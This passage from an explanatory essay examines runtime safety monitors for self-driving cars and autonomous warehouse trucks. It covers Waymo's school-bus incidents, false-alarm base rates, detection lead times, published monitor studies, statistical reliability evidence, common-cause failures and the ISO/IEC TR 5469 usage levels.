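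The violations continued after the update. Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that the Austin school district had documented 23 by late January 2026, using evidence from cameras on the buses.

In one of these incidents, the alarm worked but a person answered it incorrectly. On 12 January, a robotaxi in Austin stopped for a bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant replied "No", and the robotaxi drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, adds that five other vehicles passed the bus.

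A monitor would have needed to recognise the flashing lights or the extended arm, and to keep the robotaxi still while they were active, whatever the assistant answered. This may be difficult. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that Waymo met the school district in December to review data on light patterns and conditions. If the robotaxi's cameras misread the lights, a monitor that uses the same classification would not detect the error.

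Waymo replies that its vehicles safely pass thousands of school buses a week, that none of these incidents led to a collision, and that human drivers do worse. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* quotes Waymo's safety chief as saying that human drivers in Austin commit more than 10,000 violations a year. A fair comparison would need the number of buses each group encountered. In November 2026, NHTSA began to investigate whether the update was adequate, because most of the incidents happened after it. Waymo said it had received no citations since March (*US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, from The Straits Times).

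### Foreseeable in hindsight

An analyst could have named the main danger in each of these cases beforehand, at least in general terms. This supports Hong and colleagues, but less than it seems to. Investigators know how an accident ended, which makes the path to it look obvious, and they seldom write reports about accidents that a good analysis prevented. The details a designer would have needed were also much harder to foresee than the danger itself. In Tempe, more people would have thought of a pedestrian crossing the road than of software that loses its record of her path each time it reclassifies her.

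### Indicators that the analysis is wrong

Even if some hazards will always be missing from the list, engineers can monitor the assumptions behind it. UL 4600, an American standard for the safety of autonomous products, does this with safety performance indicators, such as the one Herd and Heinemann linked to a claim about detecting traffic cones. A measurement that crosses its threshold casts doubt on the claim, and can also show that a hazard is missing from the list before anyone knows what it is.

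The truck's designers might claim that the planner nearly always slows down for people by itself, so the scanner has to make an emergency stop at most once in 1,000 hours. Twenty trucks that each work 100 hours a week should then average no more than two such stops a week. Suppose they have nine in one week. If the claim were true and the stops were independent, nine or more would occur by chance in only about one week in 4,200. Something in the analysis is wrong, and the manager can slow the trucks while engineers study the recordings. They might find that visitors have started wearing orange vests.

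This indicator works because the scanner detects people independently of the planner, and because emergency stops are much more common than injuries. Waymo could have used a stricter indicator, with a threshold of zero for driving past an extended stop arm, but only if it had a reliable way to detect violations. NHTSA asked Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) how it monitors compliance with signals on buses and how it first learned of each incident.

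Someone also has to act on the indicators. In Germany, employers must assess the risks of work equipment before putting it into service and review the assessment regularly (Gesmann-Nuissl and Meyer, *Smart but Safe*). Chambers recommends additional reviews when a trigger occurs, but warns that both periodic and triggered reviews can miss risks that change over time. An indicator shortens the delay in noticing a new hazard only if its designers chose to measure something the hazard affects.

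### Dangers that no sensor measures

Monitoring cannot detect a hazard that affects nothing it measures. Suppose the trucks start carrying heavier pallets across an upper floor, and the floor slowly cracks under them. Every indicator would stay within its threshold until the floor gave way. The trucks would still keep their distance from people, deliver on time and never trigger the scanner. A monitor for unfamiliar inputs would not flag the camera images, because the floor would look the same from above.

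Leveson's theory holds that a controller can control a process only if it can determine the state of that process. A strain gauge under the floor would meet this condition, but someone would install one only if they already suspected a problem with the floor. Broad measurements, such as unexplained stops or workers' reports of near misses, cover more hazards than narrow ones but give less information about the cause. A worker who notices a new crack can report it without any sensor.

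### Evidence that would settle the disagreement

Neither side has run the most direct test of its claim. Hong and colleagues illustrate theirs with an example, while Williams and Yampolskiy argue from theory and past failures. A fair test would begin with several teams analysing the same truck by different methods, such as an ordinary ISO 12100 assessment, STPA, and STPA with a language model. Each team would work the same number of hours and submit its list of hazards before the truck went into service.

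Independent investigators would then examine every accident and near miss in a large fleet over several years. Without knowing which team wrote which list, they would judge whether each list had named the hazard in enough detail for a designer to prevent it. They would also record whether a monitor had raised an alarm, and how early. Most of the data would have to come from near misses. If each method were tested on separate incidents, the investigators would need roughly 60 incidents per method to distinguish reliably between one that covers 90% of incidents and one that covers 70%.

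The severity of the missed hazards would matter as much as the percentage missed. If the best lists missed only scraped racks and late deliveries, most of the effort should go into analysis before use. If they missed events that could kill someone, and more analysis did not help, the truck would need protection that works without a complete list, such as a scanner that stops it for any object.

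## Does the alarm come in time, and how often is it wrong?

A scanner that stops a truck for any object doesn't need a list of hazards, but it also stops the truck for a loose sheet of plastic wrap. A monitor that estimates danger can ignore the plastic, but it may sometimes miss a person. Its designers have to set the threshold for raising an alarm, which affects how early alarms come, how many dangers the monitor misses and how many alarms are false.

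Suppose the monitor gives every worker near the aisle a danger score between 0 and 1. For a worker who is about to step out, the score reaches 0.2 three seconds before the truck would hit her, 0.5 at two seconds and 0.9 at one second. The truck takes 1.63 s to stop, so with a threshold of 0.9 the alarm comes too late even if it is always right. A threshold of 0.2 leaves enough time, but workers who only walk up to a shelf beside the aisle may also score 0.2 and trigger false alarms. With a threshold of 0.5, the truck stops with about 0.4 s to spare, but some alarms are still false.

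A developer can make a bad monitor look good by reporting only one of three results: the share of failures caught, the lead time or the false-positive rate. For example, a monitor that sounds its alarm constantly catches every failure and always warns early, but it also sounds when nothing is wrong. *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a study of simulated cars, therefore uses all three to evaluate monitors.

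### What a second of delay costs

Any time the monitor needs for its judgement comes on top of the 0.3 s before the brakes take hold. If the monitor takes t seconds, the truck's stopping distance at speed v is

v × (t + 0.3) + v²/(2 × 1.5).

For a truck moving at 2 m/s, one extra second of delay before braking lengthens the stopping distance from 1.93 m to 3.93 m, because the truck travels another 2 m before it starts to slow down. If a worker is walking towards the truck, the required distance grows from 4.5 m to 8.1 m, because she keeps walking too. To stop within 1.93 m despite the delay, the truck would have to drive at 1.15 m/s, a little over half its original speed.

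Monitors differ greatly in speed. *EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) describes FusionMonitor, a learned monitor for self-driving cars that takes 2.49 ms per judgement. The table compares it with two monitors for robot arms and a vision-language model that takes ten seconds. The times come from different computers, so only large differences are meaningful.

| Monitor | Time per judgement | Stopping distance at 2 m/s |
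|---|---|---|
| FusionMonitor | 2.49 ms | 1.94 m |
| Xu and colleagues' score | 0.04 s | 2.01 m |
| STAC, with 256 sampled plans | 1.45 s | 4.83 m |
| Vision-language model (illustrative) | 10 s | 21.93 m |

A simulator can hide such delays, because simulated time can pause while the software computes. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) tests whether a car can avoid another vehicle at a crossing, but the software needed so much computation that the simulation ran slower than real time. Such a test can show that the software picks the right action, but not that it would do so soon enough on a road.

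Fast computation does not guarantee an early warning either. In its two test settings, FusionMonitor warned of collisions a median of 4.2 s and 2.8 s ahead. Both medians exceed the 1.63 s the truck needs, but half of the warnings in each setting came later than the median, and the latest ones matter most. The share of warnings that came at least 1.63 s ahead would be more useful to a truck designer.

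### One true alarm in 630

Real danger is rare in a reasonably safe warehouse, so most alarms can be false even if the monitor is good. Divide 1,000 hours of one truck's work into 60,000 windows of one minute, and suppose a worker is in danger in one of them. The monitor detects 95% of dangers and raises a false alarm in 1% of the harmless windows. That makes about 600 false alarms and, in all likelihood, one true one. If p is the share of windows that are dangerous, D the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate,

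share of alarms that are true = pD / (pD + (1 − p)F).

Here, about one alarm in 630 is true. Better detection would hardly help, because even if the monitor caught every danger, only about one alarm in 600 would be true. For one alarm in ten to be true, the false-alarm rate has to fall to about 0.014%, or one false alarm per 7,000 harmless windows.

With 50 trucks, a 1% rate produces 50 × 60 × 1% = 30 false alarms an hour, five times the usual limit for a supervisor. At 0.014%, the supervisor would get one about every two hours and 20 minutes.

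The share of alarms that are true also depends on where the truck is. At a busy corner where one window in 100 is dangerous, nearly half of the same monitor's alarms would be true. Designers could let the monitor stop the truck only at such corners, but then it would not help elsewhere.

Test results can mislead for the same reason, because researchers usually test monitors where danger is common. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, developed RiskMonitor, which reads the intermediate outputs of a car's driving model and predicts whether the planned path will bring the car too close to another road user. They tested one version on recordings of real driving, where 8% of the plans were dangerous, and on simulated dangerous scenes, where 50% were. With the threshold set to catch half of the dangerous plans, 63%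 of the alarms were correct on the recordings and 95% in the simulator.

The published figures imply that the monitor flagged about 2.6% of the harmless plans in both tests. The result looks far better in the simulator only because a larger share of the plans there were dangerous. If the monitor flagged the truck's one-minute windows at the same rates, about one alarm in 3,100 would be true.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

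In 2022, Joris Guérin and colleagues proposed a way to put the benefits and costs of a monitor on one scale, in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*. They give the machine one score for safety, S, and another for useful work, M. With f for the perception model alone, (f, m) for the model with its monitor, and f* for perfect perception, the three measures are

safety gain = S(f, m) − S(f)

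residual hazard = S(f*) − S(f, m)

availability cost = M(f) − M(f, m),

each averaged over the situations the machine will meet. The first two add up to the whole hazard that perception errors cause. If such errors would lead to ten collisions in a million trips and the monitor prevents seven, the safety gain is seven and the residual hazard three. If its alarms also keep the truck standing for 4% of its working time, that is the availability cost.

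Someone still has to decide what earns a score, and the choice can reverse the verdict. Guérin and colleagues simulated a car that brakes when its camera model detects a pedestrian in front of it. The monitor stopped the car if the image had too little contrast or if detections appeared implausibly between one frame and the next. The researchers ran 53 simulations in which a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars, and disturbed most of the images with smoke, glare, noise and similar faults. They then scored the same runs in two ways:

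| What earns the score | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging frames with a detection error | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Preventing accidents | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

By the first score, the monitor caught three quarters of the errors with few false alarms. By the second, it prevented half of the accidents, about four of eight, but reduced the car's availability by 80%. A false alarm in one frame barely affects a score that counts frames, but each alarm ended the run, so a single false alarm near the start prevented nearly all of that run's driving. The researchers also assumed that the car stopped instantly, which no real vehicle can do.

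False alarms can also create danger. In another of their tests, a drone that has lost its bearings looks for a place to land, and a monitor rejects zones that seem to contain roads or buildings. If the monitor rejects every good zone, the drone opens a parachute and comes down wherever it is. The safety gain was 0.805 when the score counted only how well the monitor rejected bad zones, but 0.108 when the score compared the landing places the drone chose with and without the monitor. In some cases the gain was negative. A needless emergency stop by the truck could also cause harm if it threw a pallet off the forks.

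### Unfamiliar inputs and actual errors

Examples of dangerous errors are scarce, so many developers test their monitors on a substitute task, such as detecting images that differ from the training data. Guérin and colleagues tested how well this substitute works, using a network that classifies small photographs. They changed the brightness of the test images and compared two simple monitors. One used the classifier's internal features, and the other used features from an autoencoder, a separate network that learns to compress and reconstruct images.

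The autoencoder monitor was much better at detecting the changed brightness, but according to their figures, it flagged 57% of the classifier's wrong answers and 45% of its right ones, which is only slightly better than guessing. The other monitor flagged 23% of both, so its alarms carried no information about errors. Neither monitor was meant to be a strong design, but the experiment still shows that a monitor's success at finding unusual images is poor evidence that it can find mistakes. A 2025 survey by Ferreira and colleagues likewise recommends judging monitors by the wrong predictions they detect, and Xiong and colleagues follow this recommendation in their own tests.

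Uncertainty has a similar weakness. Xiong and colleagues' comparison included Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the driving model several times with random parts switched off and measures how much the planned paths differ. On the recordings, it scored a dangerous plan higher than a harmless one 64% of the time, compared with 79% for a simple rule that checks whether the planned path overlaps the predicted paths of other road users, and 90% for the best version of RiskMonitor. In the simulator, dropout did so 50% of the time, which is no better than chance.

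An earlier study, *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024), reports that deep ensembles, which compare several separately trained models, detected most failures of a simulated car without any false alarms. In Xiong and colleagues' tests, by contrast, an ensemble of five models reached 82% with one driving model and 70% with another, even with the overlap rule added. Perhaps this is because the failures were different. Several models are likely to disagree when a car fails because conditions are strange, but in ordinary city traffic they can all assign high confidence to the same bad plan.

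A monitor may not need access to a driving model's internals to detect failures well. Advani (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, compared monitors that read a model's internal activations with monitors that used only visible information, such as the car's motion and planned path. For one planner, the monitors using visible information ranked 92.4% of pairs correctly, compared with 86.8% for those using activations. For a model that draws road maps, the figures were 82.5% and 78.0%. The study counted large errors in a plan or map as failures, not crashes. For anyone who buys a truck with a closed AI system, a monitor built from outside may be just as good as one with internal access.

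### Predicting driving failures

Most research on predicting failures uses simulated cars because they can crash thousands of times without risk to anyone. In 2019, there was hardly any work on giving a warning while the car was driving. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco and Calzana, 2019) introduced SelfOracle, whose best version uses an autoencoder trained on images of normal driving. The autoencoder reconstructs unfamiliar scenes less accurately, and a large enough reconstruction error triggers the alarm. To set the threshold, Stocco and Calzana fitted a gamma distribution to the reconstruction errors from normal driving and chose the value that only 5% of them should exceed.

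The tests of SelfOracle used three driving models on three tracks, in rain, snow, fog and changing daylight. An alarm counted as a success only if it fell within a window of about 3 s that ended more than 4 s before the car crashed or left the road. SelfOracle caught 405 of 526 failures (77%) and raised false alarms in 1,027 of 8,649 harmless windows (12%). So 28% of its alarms were true, in a test where failures were common. A stricter threshold cut the false alarm rate to 5% but caught only 56% of the failures.

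An hour contains 1,200 three-second windows, so a false alarm rate of 12% would mean roughly 140 false alarms an hour. In normal weather, the stricter threshold gave false alarms in only 0.2% of windows, or two to three an hour. That is still too many for one person watching 50 trucks.

Stocco and Calzana also reported warnings up to 6 s ahead, but advised caution about this figure. The simulated weather got worse gradually, so a monitor that responded only to bad weather would also have raised its alarm well before many of the crashes. A similar monitor on the truck might predict a collision because the warehouse lights are dim. That warning might be useful, but it would give little information about which worker was in danger.

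Later systems use more than the camera image. FusionMonitor combines the detected obstacles, their predicted paths, the car's own plan and its control commands, because these can contradict each other even if each looks normal. With false positives in 5% of frames, it identified up to 38 percentage points more of the frames before a collision than the best earlier monitor. Cheng and colleagues also used the monitor's mistakes to choose the next simulations for its training. Compared with other ways of choosing simulations, this raised its F1 score on previously missed dangers by up to 13 points.

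False alarms in 5% of frames add up to 3 s of every minute. If a typical false alarm lasted 3 s, each vehicle would produce 60 an hour.

Xiong and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by joining consecutive alarms into single events. On the recordings of real driving, with one false alarm every two minutes, the best version of RiskMonitor caught 34% to 54% of dangerous episodes, depending on the driving model. With one every 30 s, it caught 71% to 84%. If fifty trucks each had one false alarm every two minutes, they would produce 25 false alarms a minute. However, the driving models planned something dangerous every 26 to 45 s, so these were not false alarms in otherwise safe driving.

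Some researchers have tested whether an alarm can prevent the crash. In the simulator, Xiong and colleagues made the car brake to a standstill when RiskMonitor raised an alarm, and the collision rate fell from 63.9% to 23.7%. Braking prevented almost all collisions with stationary obstacles, but it helped less when another vehicle approached head-on, because a stopped car is still in that vehicle's path. In those runs, the car crashed 55.6% of the time, compared with 85.2% without the monitor. *Argus* (2025) describes a monitor that takes control when the planned path looks unsafe. With three driving models, the monitor prevented 64% of safety violations and raised the average driving score by 150%, which suggests that it did not prevent violations simply by keeping the cars still.

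An early alarm can also fail because the driving software does not act on it. *AutoAgent0* (2026) compares several monitors in simulations where animals cross the road in front of a car. A safe-distance rule requested braking in time, but the software kept the original plan because it had a higher score, and the car hit the animals. A monitor based on uncertainty never raised an alarm. These are selected examples and give no failure rates. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), most of the remaining failures happened after the monitor had already activated the fallback controller, which could not recover in dense traffic, so a better monitor would not have prevented them.

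Failure prediction is easier to use in testing than on a working truck, because a false alarm wastes a few simulations instead of stopping the truck. In *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Naziri and Stocco (2025) look for near misses in simulated drives and then try small variations of each one. They found 38% more failures this way than with an existing failure predictor.

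### What simulation leaves open

Simulation can measure how many dangers a monitor catches, at least among those its designers thought of simulating. It is much less useful for measuring false alarms in ordinary work. Every scene in the simulator Xiong and colleagues used was dangerous, so they could not tell how often the braking would have disturbed a normal journey. Their recordings of normal driving lasted 50 minutes, too short to measure a rate of one false alarm an hour, and they do not claim that RiskMonitor is ready for use on roads.

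For the truck, evidence about false alarms is easier to collect than evidence about misses. To show with 95% confidence that false alarms occur in fewer than 0.014% of one-minute windows, a developer needs about 350 hours without one. Fifty trucks accumulate that in a seven-hour shift, and the monitor can run silently while the scanner protects people as usual. To show with the same confidence that the monitor detects at least 95% of dangers, the developer needs 59 dangers in a row without a miss, which would take about 59,000 hours of work at one danger per 1,000 hours. A sensible developer would therefore count false alarms in the warehouse and test for misses with dummies and simulations.

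Real data can also show that a model predicts less than it appears to. In *BATON*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected recordings from 173 drivers who used driver-assistance systems on ordinary roads, and tested whether models could predict when a driver would take back control. At one false alarm an hour, the best model caught 28% of these takeovers, with a median warning of 3 s. Without access to the driver's own inputs, such as steering and pedal movements, no model caught more than 2%. The models had mostly recognised takeovers that were already beginning. Drivers take over for many harmless reasons, so machine failures may be easier to predict, but a monitor for the truck should still be tested to check that its alarms come before the scanner starts to brake.

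Results from different studies are hard to compare because researchers variously count false alarms per frame, per 3 s window, per run or per minute. Kim and colleagues describe safety evaluation for robots that handle objects as similarly fragmented. A buyer should ask for the number of false alarms per working hour and the share of dangers that the monitor detects early enough to stop.

### Making false alarms cheaper or rarer

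Developers have three main replies to the false-alarm problem, and each gives up some protection.

A graded response reduces the time lost to false alarms. Suppose the truck from the base-rate example raises its 600 false alarms in 1,000 hours. If each alarm stops the truck for one minute, the truck loses ten hours. If each alarm only halves the truck's speed for ten seconds, the truck loses 50 minutes. The throttle release that Bansal and colleagues tested also keeps the vehicle moving.

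A truck that slows at a low danger threshold and stops only at a high one travels further than a truck that stops at the low threshold. Suppose the danger score crosses the low threshold one second before the high one. Measured from the first crossing, a truck that stops at once travels 1.93 m. One that slows towards 1 m/s and then stops at the high threshold travels 2.27 m, and one that does nothing until the high threshold travels 3.93 m. The graded response therefore adds about a third of a metre to the shortest stop. That seems acceptable for most alarms, but not when a worker is standing 2 m away, because the truck would reach the worker before it stopped.

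Combining several checks before raising an alarm makes false alarms rarer. SelfOracle averages its score over several images so that one odd image does not trigger an alarm. A stricter version requires several alarms in a row. If the truck's monitor checks ten times a second and must raise three alarms in a row, the extra 0.2 s adds 40 cm to the stopping distance. If errors were independent, a false-alarm rate of 1% per check would fall to one in a million, and a detection rate of 95% would fall to 86% for a danger that lasts only three checks. But errors are seldom independent, because something like a reflection on a wet floor will look much the same a tenth of a second later.

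*Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) shows that waiting for confirmation can lead to missed collisions and late braking. Its emergency brake requires evidence from consecutive scans. In simulations of obstacles crossing the vehicle's path, it braked needlessly in only 799 of 71,497 harmless trials (1.1%), but missed 24% of the 34,663 collisions that braking could have avoided. When it did brake, the command came on average 0.35 s before impact. The truck's brakes take 0.3 s to take hold, so a command that late would reduce its speed by less than 0.1 m/s. The design is a last resort for obstacles that appear suddenly, and relies on the main driving system for the rest. When a vehicle ahead braked, which stays in view much longer, the system missed only 75 of 140,292 avoidable collisions.

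Requiring two monitors to agree, as FIPER does with its two signals, reduces false alarms without adding a delay. If two independent monitors like the one in the base-rate example had to agree, they would give six false alarms in 1,000 hours instead of 600, and about one alarm in eight would be true. They would also miss nearly 10% of dangers instead of 5%, which is tolerable if the scanner still provides the last layer of protection.

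These figures no longer hold if the two monitors make the same mistakes. If one in ten of the first monitor's false alarms also sets off the second, perhaps because both cameras pick up the same reflection, the number of false alarms shared by both rises from six to 60, and only one alarm in about 67 is true.

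## Can a monitor be shown to be reliable and independent?

If a reflection misleads two cameras, the scanner still stops the truck as long as it keeps its full protective field. But the manufacturer might shorten that field from 4.5 m to 2.3 m on the grounds that a learned monitor slows the truck whenever somebody walks towards it. The safety of a worker who keeps walking would then depend on the monitor, so the manufacturer would have to show that the monitor works and that whatever misleads the truck does not also mislead the monitor.

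### Credit for reducing risk

Safety engineers "take credit" for a protective measure when they count it in their calculation of the remaining risk, as they do with a supervisor's response to an alarm.

To claim credit for a monitor, the manufacturer has to define the dangerous event precisely enough to test, such as a worker walking towards the truck from ahead. The whole chain from sensor to brakes must prevent the harm in time and fail no more often than the required level allows. Misread images count as failures just as broken wires do, because either can leave the worker unprotected. The cause of the dangerous event must not also disable the monitor. The evidence must come from the software version and working conditions that the truck will have in use.

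Engineers justify a conventional safety function with component data and checks against a written specification. Neither suits the errors a monitor learns, because no handbook lists the failure rate of a trained network and no specification describes what every possible person looks like. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) observe in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* that developers use machine learning because they cannot program the task directly, so the training data has to serve as the specification.

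Bensalem and colleagues also doubt that mathematical proof can fill the gap. Tools that check whether small changes to an image could alter a network's answer work only for small networks, or for changes to a small part of the input. Engineers can sometimes argue that a conventional program may contain no faults, but Bensalem and colleagues consider this unrealistic for learned models because testers find failures in them too easily. The remaining option is statistical evidence.

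### Three million hours without a failure

If dangerous failures occur independently at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in N hours is e^(−λN). The 95% upper bound on the rate is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

e^(−λN) = 0.05, so λ = 2.996/N, or about 3/N.

Performance level d allows fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours. To show this from operating experience alone, a manufacturer needs 3 million hours without a failure. One machine running day and night would take 342 years, and 1,000 machines would take about four months. A hundred trucks that each work 6,000 hours a year would take five years. If one failure occurs along the way, the manufacturer needs about 4.7 million hours. Performance level e requires ten times as many hours.

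An hour without a recorded failure is evidence that the monitor is reliable only if somebody would have noticed a failure. If the monitor fails to detect a worker and she steps aside, there is no accident and the log shows no failure. The manufacturer needs another sensor, or people who check recordings, to find such misses.

The reliability needed per encounter also depends on how often encounters occur. If workers cross the truck's path 20 times an hour and each crossing requires a response, a limit of one failure in a million hours allows one miss in 20 million crossings. A monitor that responded to 95% of crossings would fail about once an hour, a million times the allowed rate.

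Bensalem and colleagues connect this kind of error rate to IEC 61508. They weight each possible input x by O(x), the probability of meeting it in use, and add up the weights of all inputs that the model gets wrong:

G = Σ O(x) × e(x),

where e(x) is 1 if the model is wrong about x and 0 otherwise. G then equals the standard's probability of failure on demand, the chance that a function fails when something calls on it. After n demands without a failure, the 95% upper bound on G is about 3/n.

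This makes a modest credit much easier to demonstrate than a performance level. For a tenfold reduction, the monitor must fail in at most 10% of dangerous events, and demonstrating that takes 29 events in a row without a miss. A hundredfold reduction takes 299. If each truck encounters one real danger per 1,000 hours of work, a hundred trucks will encounter 29 in less than three weeks and 299 in about six months.

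### Evidence that expires

The count of operating hours starts again when the software changes. Suppose 1,000 machines run day and night, and their supplier retrains the monitor every month. Each version accumulates about 730,000 hours, enough to show at best a failure rate below 4.1 per million hours, which is about four times the limit for performance level d. When programmers change a line of conventional code, they can trace which functions it affects and repeat the tests for those functions. Retraining can alter all of a network's values, so they can't tell in the same way which earlier test results still apply.

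A machine that learns during operation has no fixed version. *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) warns that continuous improvement moves a function away from the behaviour engineers tested. This improvement can also favour common situations over rare but critical ones.

The supplier could freeze the monitor and update only the planner. This preserves more of the evidence, but a new planner may steer the machine closer to the racks, so the monitor sees workers at shorter distances and from different angles. A monitor like SAFE, which reads the planner's internal activations, has to change whenever the planner does.

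Moving the truck to another warehouse changes O(x) even if the software stays the same. Suppose the monitor misses one worker in 100 in fog and none elsewhere. In the first warehouse, fog drifts in from a cold store during one crossing in 10,000, so the monitor misses one worker in a million. In the second, one crossing in 100 takes place in fog, so the monitor misses one worker in 10,000, a failure rate a hundred times higher. Three million hours in the first warehouse would therefore have provided little evidence of the monitor's reliability in the second.

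Bensalem and colleagues separate errors that come from imperfect training or an unsuitable network from those that would remain with the best possible model. More training data would help with fog, but it cannot remove the second kind of error. For example, two workers may look identical to the camera just before one of them steps out.

### One cause, two failures

The statistics so far concern the monitor alone, but its value also depends on whether it fails at the same time as the controller it watches.

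Let β be the share of the controller's dangerous failures that also disable the monitor, and let D be the monitor's detection rate in the remaining cases. The share of dangerous failures that get past the monitor is

β + (1 − β) × (1 − D).

| Detection rate D | Missed if β = 5% | Missed if β = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 14.5% | 10.9% |
| 99% | 5.95% | 1.99% |
| 99.99% | 5.01% | 1.01% |
| 100% | 5% | 1% |

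If 5% of failures affect both the controller and the monitor, the monitor can reduce the risk by a factor of 20 at most, however good its detection is. An engineer who assumes the two fail independently would expect a monitor that detects 99% of failures to reduce the risk by a factor of 100. A 99% monitor that shares few failures with the controller reduces risk more than one that shares many but detects all the others, so beyond a certain point money is better spent on separating the two systems than on improving detection.

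For a truck that steers by a learned model, the training data is an obvious shared cause of failure. In Chambers's fault tree for the self-driving factory vehicle, insufficient or biased training data appears twice because it can lead to more than one kind of failure. His table of failure modes includes contaminated training data, for example from corrupted sources or wrong manual entries, and rates it the hardest of four failure modes to detect. If the monitor is trained on the same contaminated images, it may score well in tests because the test images contain the same mistakes.

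Engineers can estimate β by collecting the controller's failures and counting how often the monitor fails with it. To show with 95% confidence that β is below 1%, they need about 300 controller failures, with the monitor working in every one. Collecting that many could take years with a good planner in a warehouse. It is easy with a poor planner in a simulator, but the simulator may leave out the dust or reflections that would disable both the planner and the monitor.

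### Other sensors, other data, other viewpoints

The usual remedy is to make the monitor different from the controller. A laser scanner keeps working when low sun blinds the camera, and a camera can show a dark, poorly reflecting object that a laser might measure badly. But thick dust can affect both, as can a fault in a shared power supply or a collision that knocks them out of position.

Training the monitor on separate data helps it avoid mistakes that come from the planner's recordings. If the planner learned from a warehouse where only experienced workers wore orange vests, a monitor trained elsewhere may not have learned the same pattern. But the two systems are often less independent than their separate data suggests. Two developers may collect their own images and still start from the same pretrained network or use the same labelling rules. Both may also have very few pictures of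 people lying on the floor, because this seldom happens.

Fixed cameras on the warehouse ceiling can see the kneeling worker in front of the forks and the one behind the rack, and they are not exposed to the truck's vibration and dirt. But they depend on a network and a central computer. If the images arrive 0.2 s later than an on-board sensor's data would, the truck and a worker walking towards it come another 72 cm closer together. One fault in the central computer could remove the protection from every truck at once. A power cut that darkens the building would blind both the ceiling cameras and the truck's camera, but not a laser scanner, which emits its own light.

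None of these measures proves independence. Each removes particular shared causes, and the manufacturer has to say which.

### Adding up the layers

Developers of AI models often call the checks around a model "guardrails". The Centre for Assuring Autonomy at the University of York examined the growing trend of guardrails in a white paper that it announced by January 2025. One guardrail is seldom enough. The argument for layered controls is that several moderately good guardrails can together achieve what none could alone, but this holds only to the extent that they fail for different reasons.

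Chambers shows both the appeal and the difficulty in a layer-of-protection analysis of the factory vehicle. The dangerous event is a navigation error that develops as conditions drift away from the training data, with an assumed frequency of once in ten years. Four layers stand between the error and a collision:

| Layer | Assumed probability of failure | Dependence or difference |
|---|---|---|
| Learned anomaly detection stops the vehicle | 0.1 | May share training data with the navigation AI |
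| A remote operator overrides the vehicle | 0.1 | Depends on an alert and quick operator |
| A second AI system avoids collisions by lidar | 0.01 | Uses a different sensor and algorithm |
| An operator presses a hard-wired emergency stop | 0.1 | Works without the AI software |

Multiplying everything gives

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁶ per year,

ten times better than the target of 10⁻⁵. Chambers notes the possible dependence of the first layer but still gives it full credit. If the drift that misleads the navigation AI also misleads the anomaly detection, the first layer contributes nothing and the result is 10⁻⁵, exactly on target. The second and fourth layers both need a person to notice the danger and act. If it is the same person, the analyst should count only one of them, and the result becomes 10⁻⁴, ten times worse than the target.

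The worksheet is conceptual, and its probabilities are assumptions. Demonstrating a failure probability of 0.01 for the lidar system would take 299 dangerous events without a miss. Chambers is more cautious in his general conclusion than in the table. He writes that nobody can assume that layers are independent, because AI failures can spread across software boundaries, and he recommends combining algorithmic, human and physical controls.

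Physical controls belong in that list because a fence does not rely on the truck's training data and software updates cannot weaken it. But a fence cannot separate trucks from workers who need to use the same aisles.

### Usage levels and technology classes

An engineer has to work out what would happen if a monitor failed before deciding how much evidence it needs. TR 5469 offers a scheme for this that sorts AI by its use and by how well engineers can assess the technology. India adopted the scheme without changes in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The table's right-hand column applies the scheme's levels to the truck.

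| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, can make automatic decisions | A learned monitor replaces part of the protective field |
| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, makes no automatic decisions | A learned check diagnoses a dirty scanner window |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | An AI tool drafts the code that triggers the brakes |
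| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot | An AI tool drafts the code of a diagnostic display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A learned monitor slows the truck early, so the scanner acts less often |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | An isolated program counts pallets |

Level C includes AI that clearly reduces risk further but whose failure would not make the remaining risk unacceptable. A learned monitor in front of a full-length protective field is in Level C. If the manufacturer shortens the field because of the monitor, the same software is classified as A1.

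Technology Class I covers AI that engineers can develop and review entirely under existing functional safety standards. For Class II, those standards cover only part of the work, but additional methods can cover the rest. For Class III, no known set of methods would reduce the risk enough. At levels A1 to C, the scheme therefore applies existing standards to Class I, sets requirements suited to the use for Class II, and offers no solution for Class III. At level D, existing standards apply to every class because the AI cannot disturb the safety function.

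Different parts of one network can fall into different classes. The software libraries that run its calculations are ordinary code, which engineers can review under IEC 61508 and place in Class I. The trained model is more likely to be Class II or III. For Class II, the technical report suggests working through three stages: collecting data, deriving a model from it, and producing outputs. At each stage, engineers choose the properties they need, find methods to achieve them, and set acceptance criteria, which they then defend in a single overall argument.

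The scheme allows AI at levels A1 to C to learn only during development. A monitor that keeps adjusting itself in the warehouse does not meet this requirement, even if its adjustments are useful.

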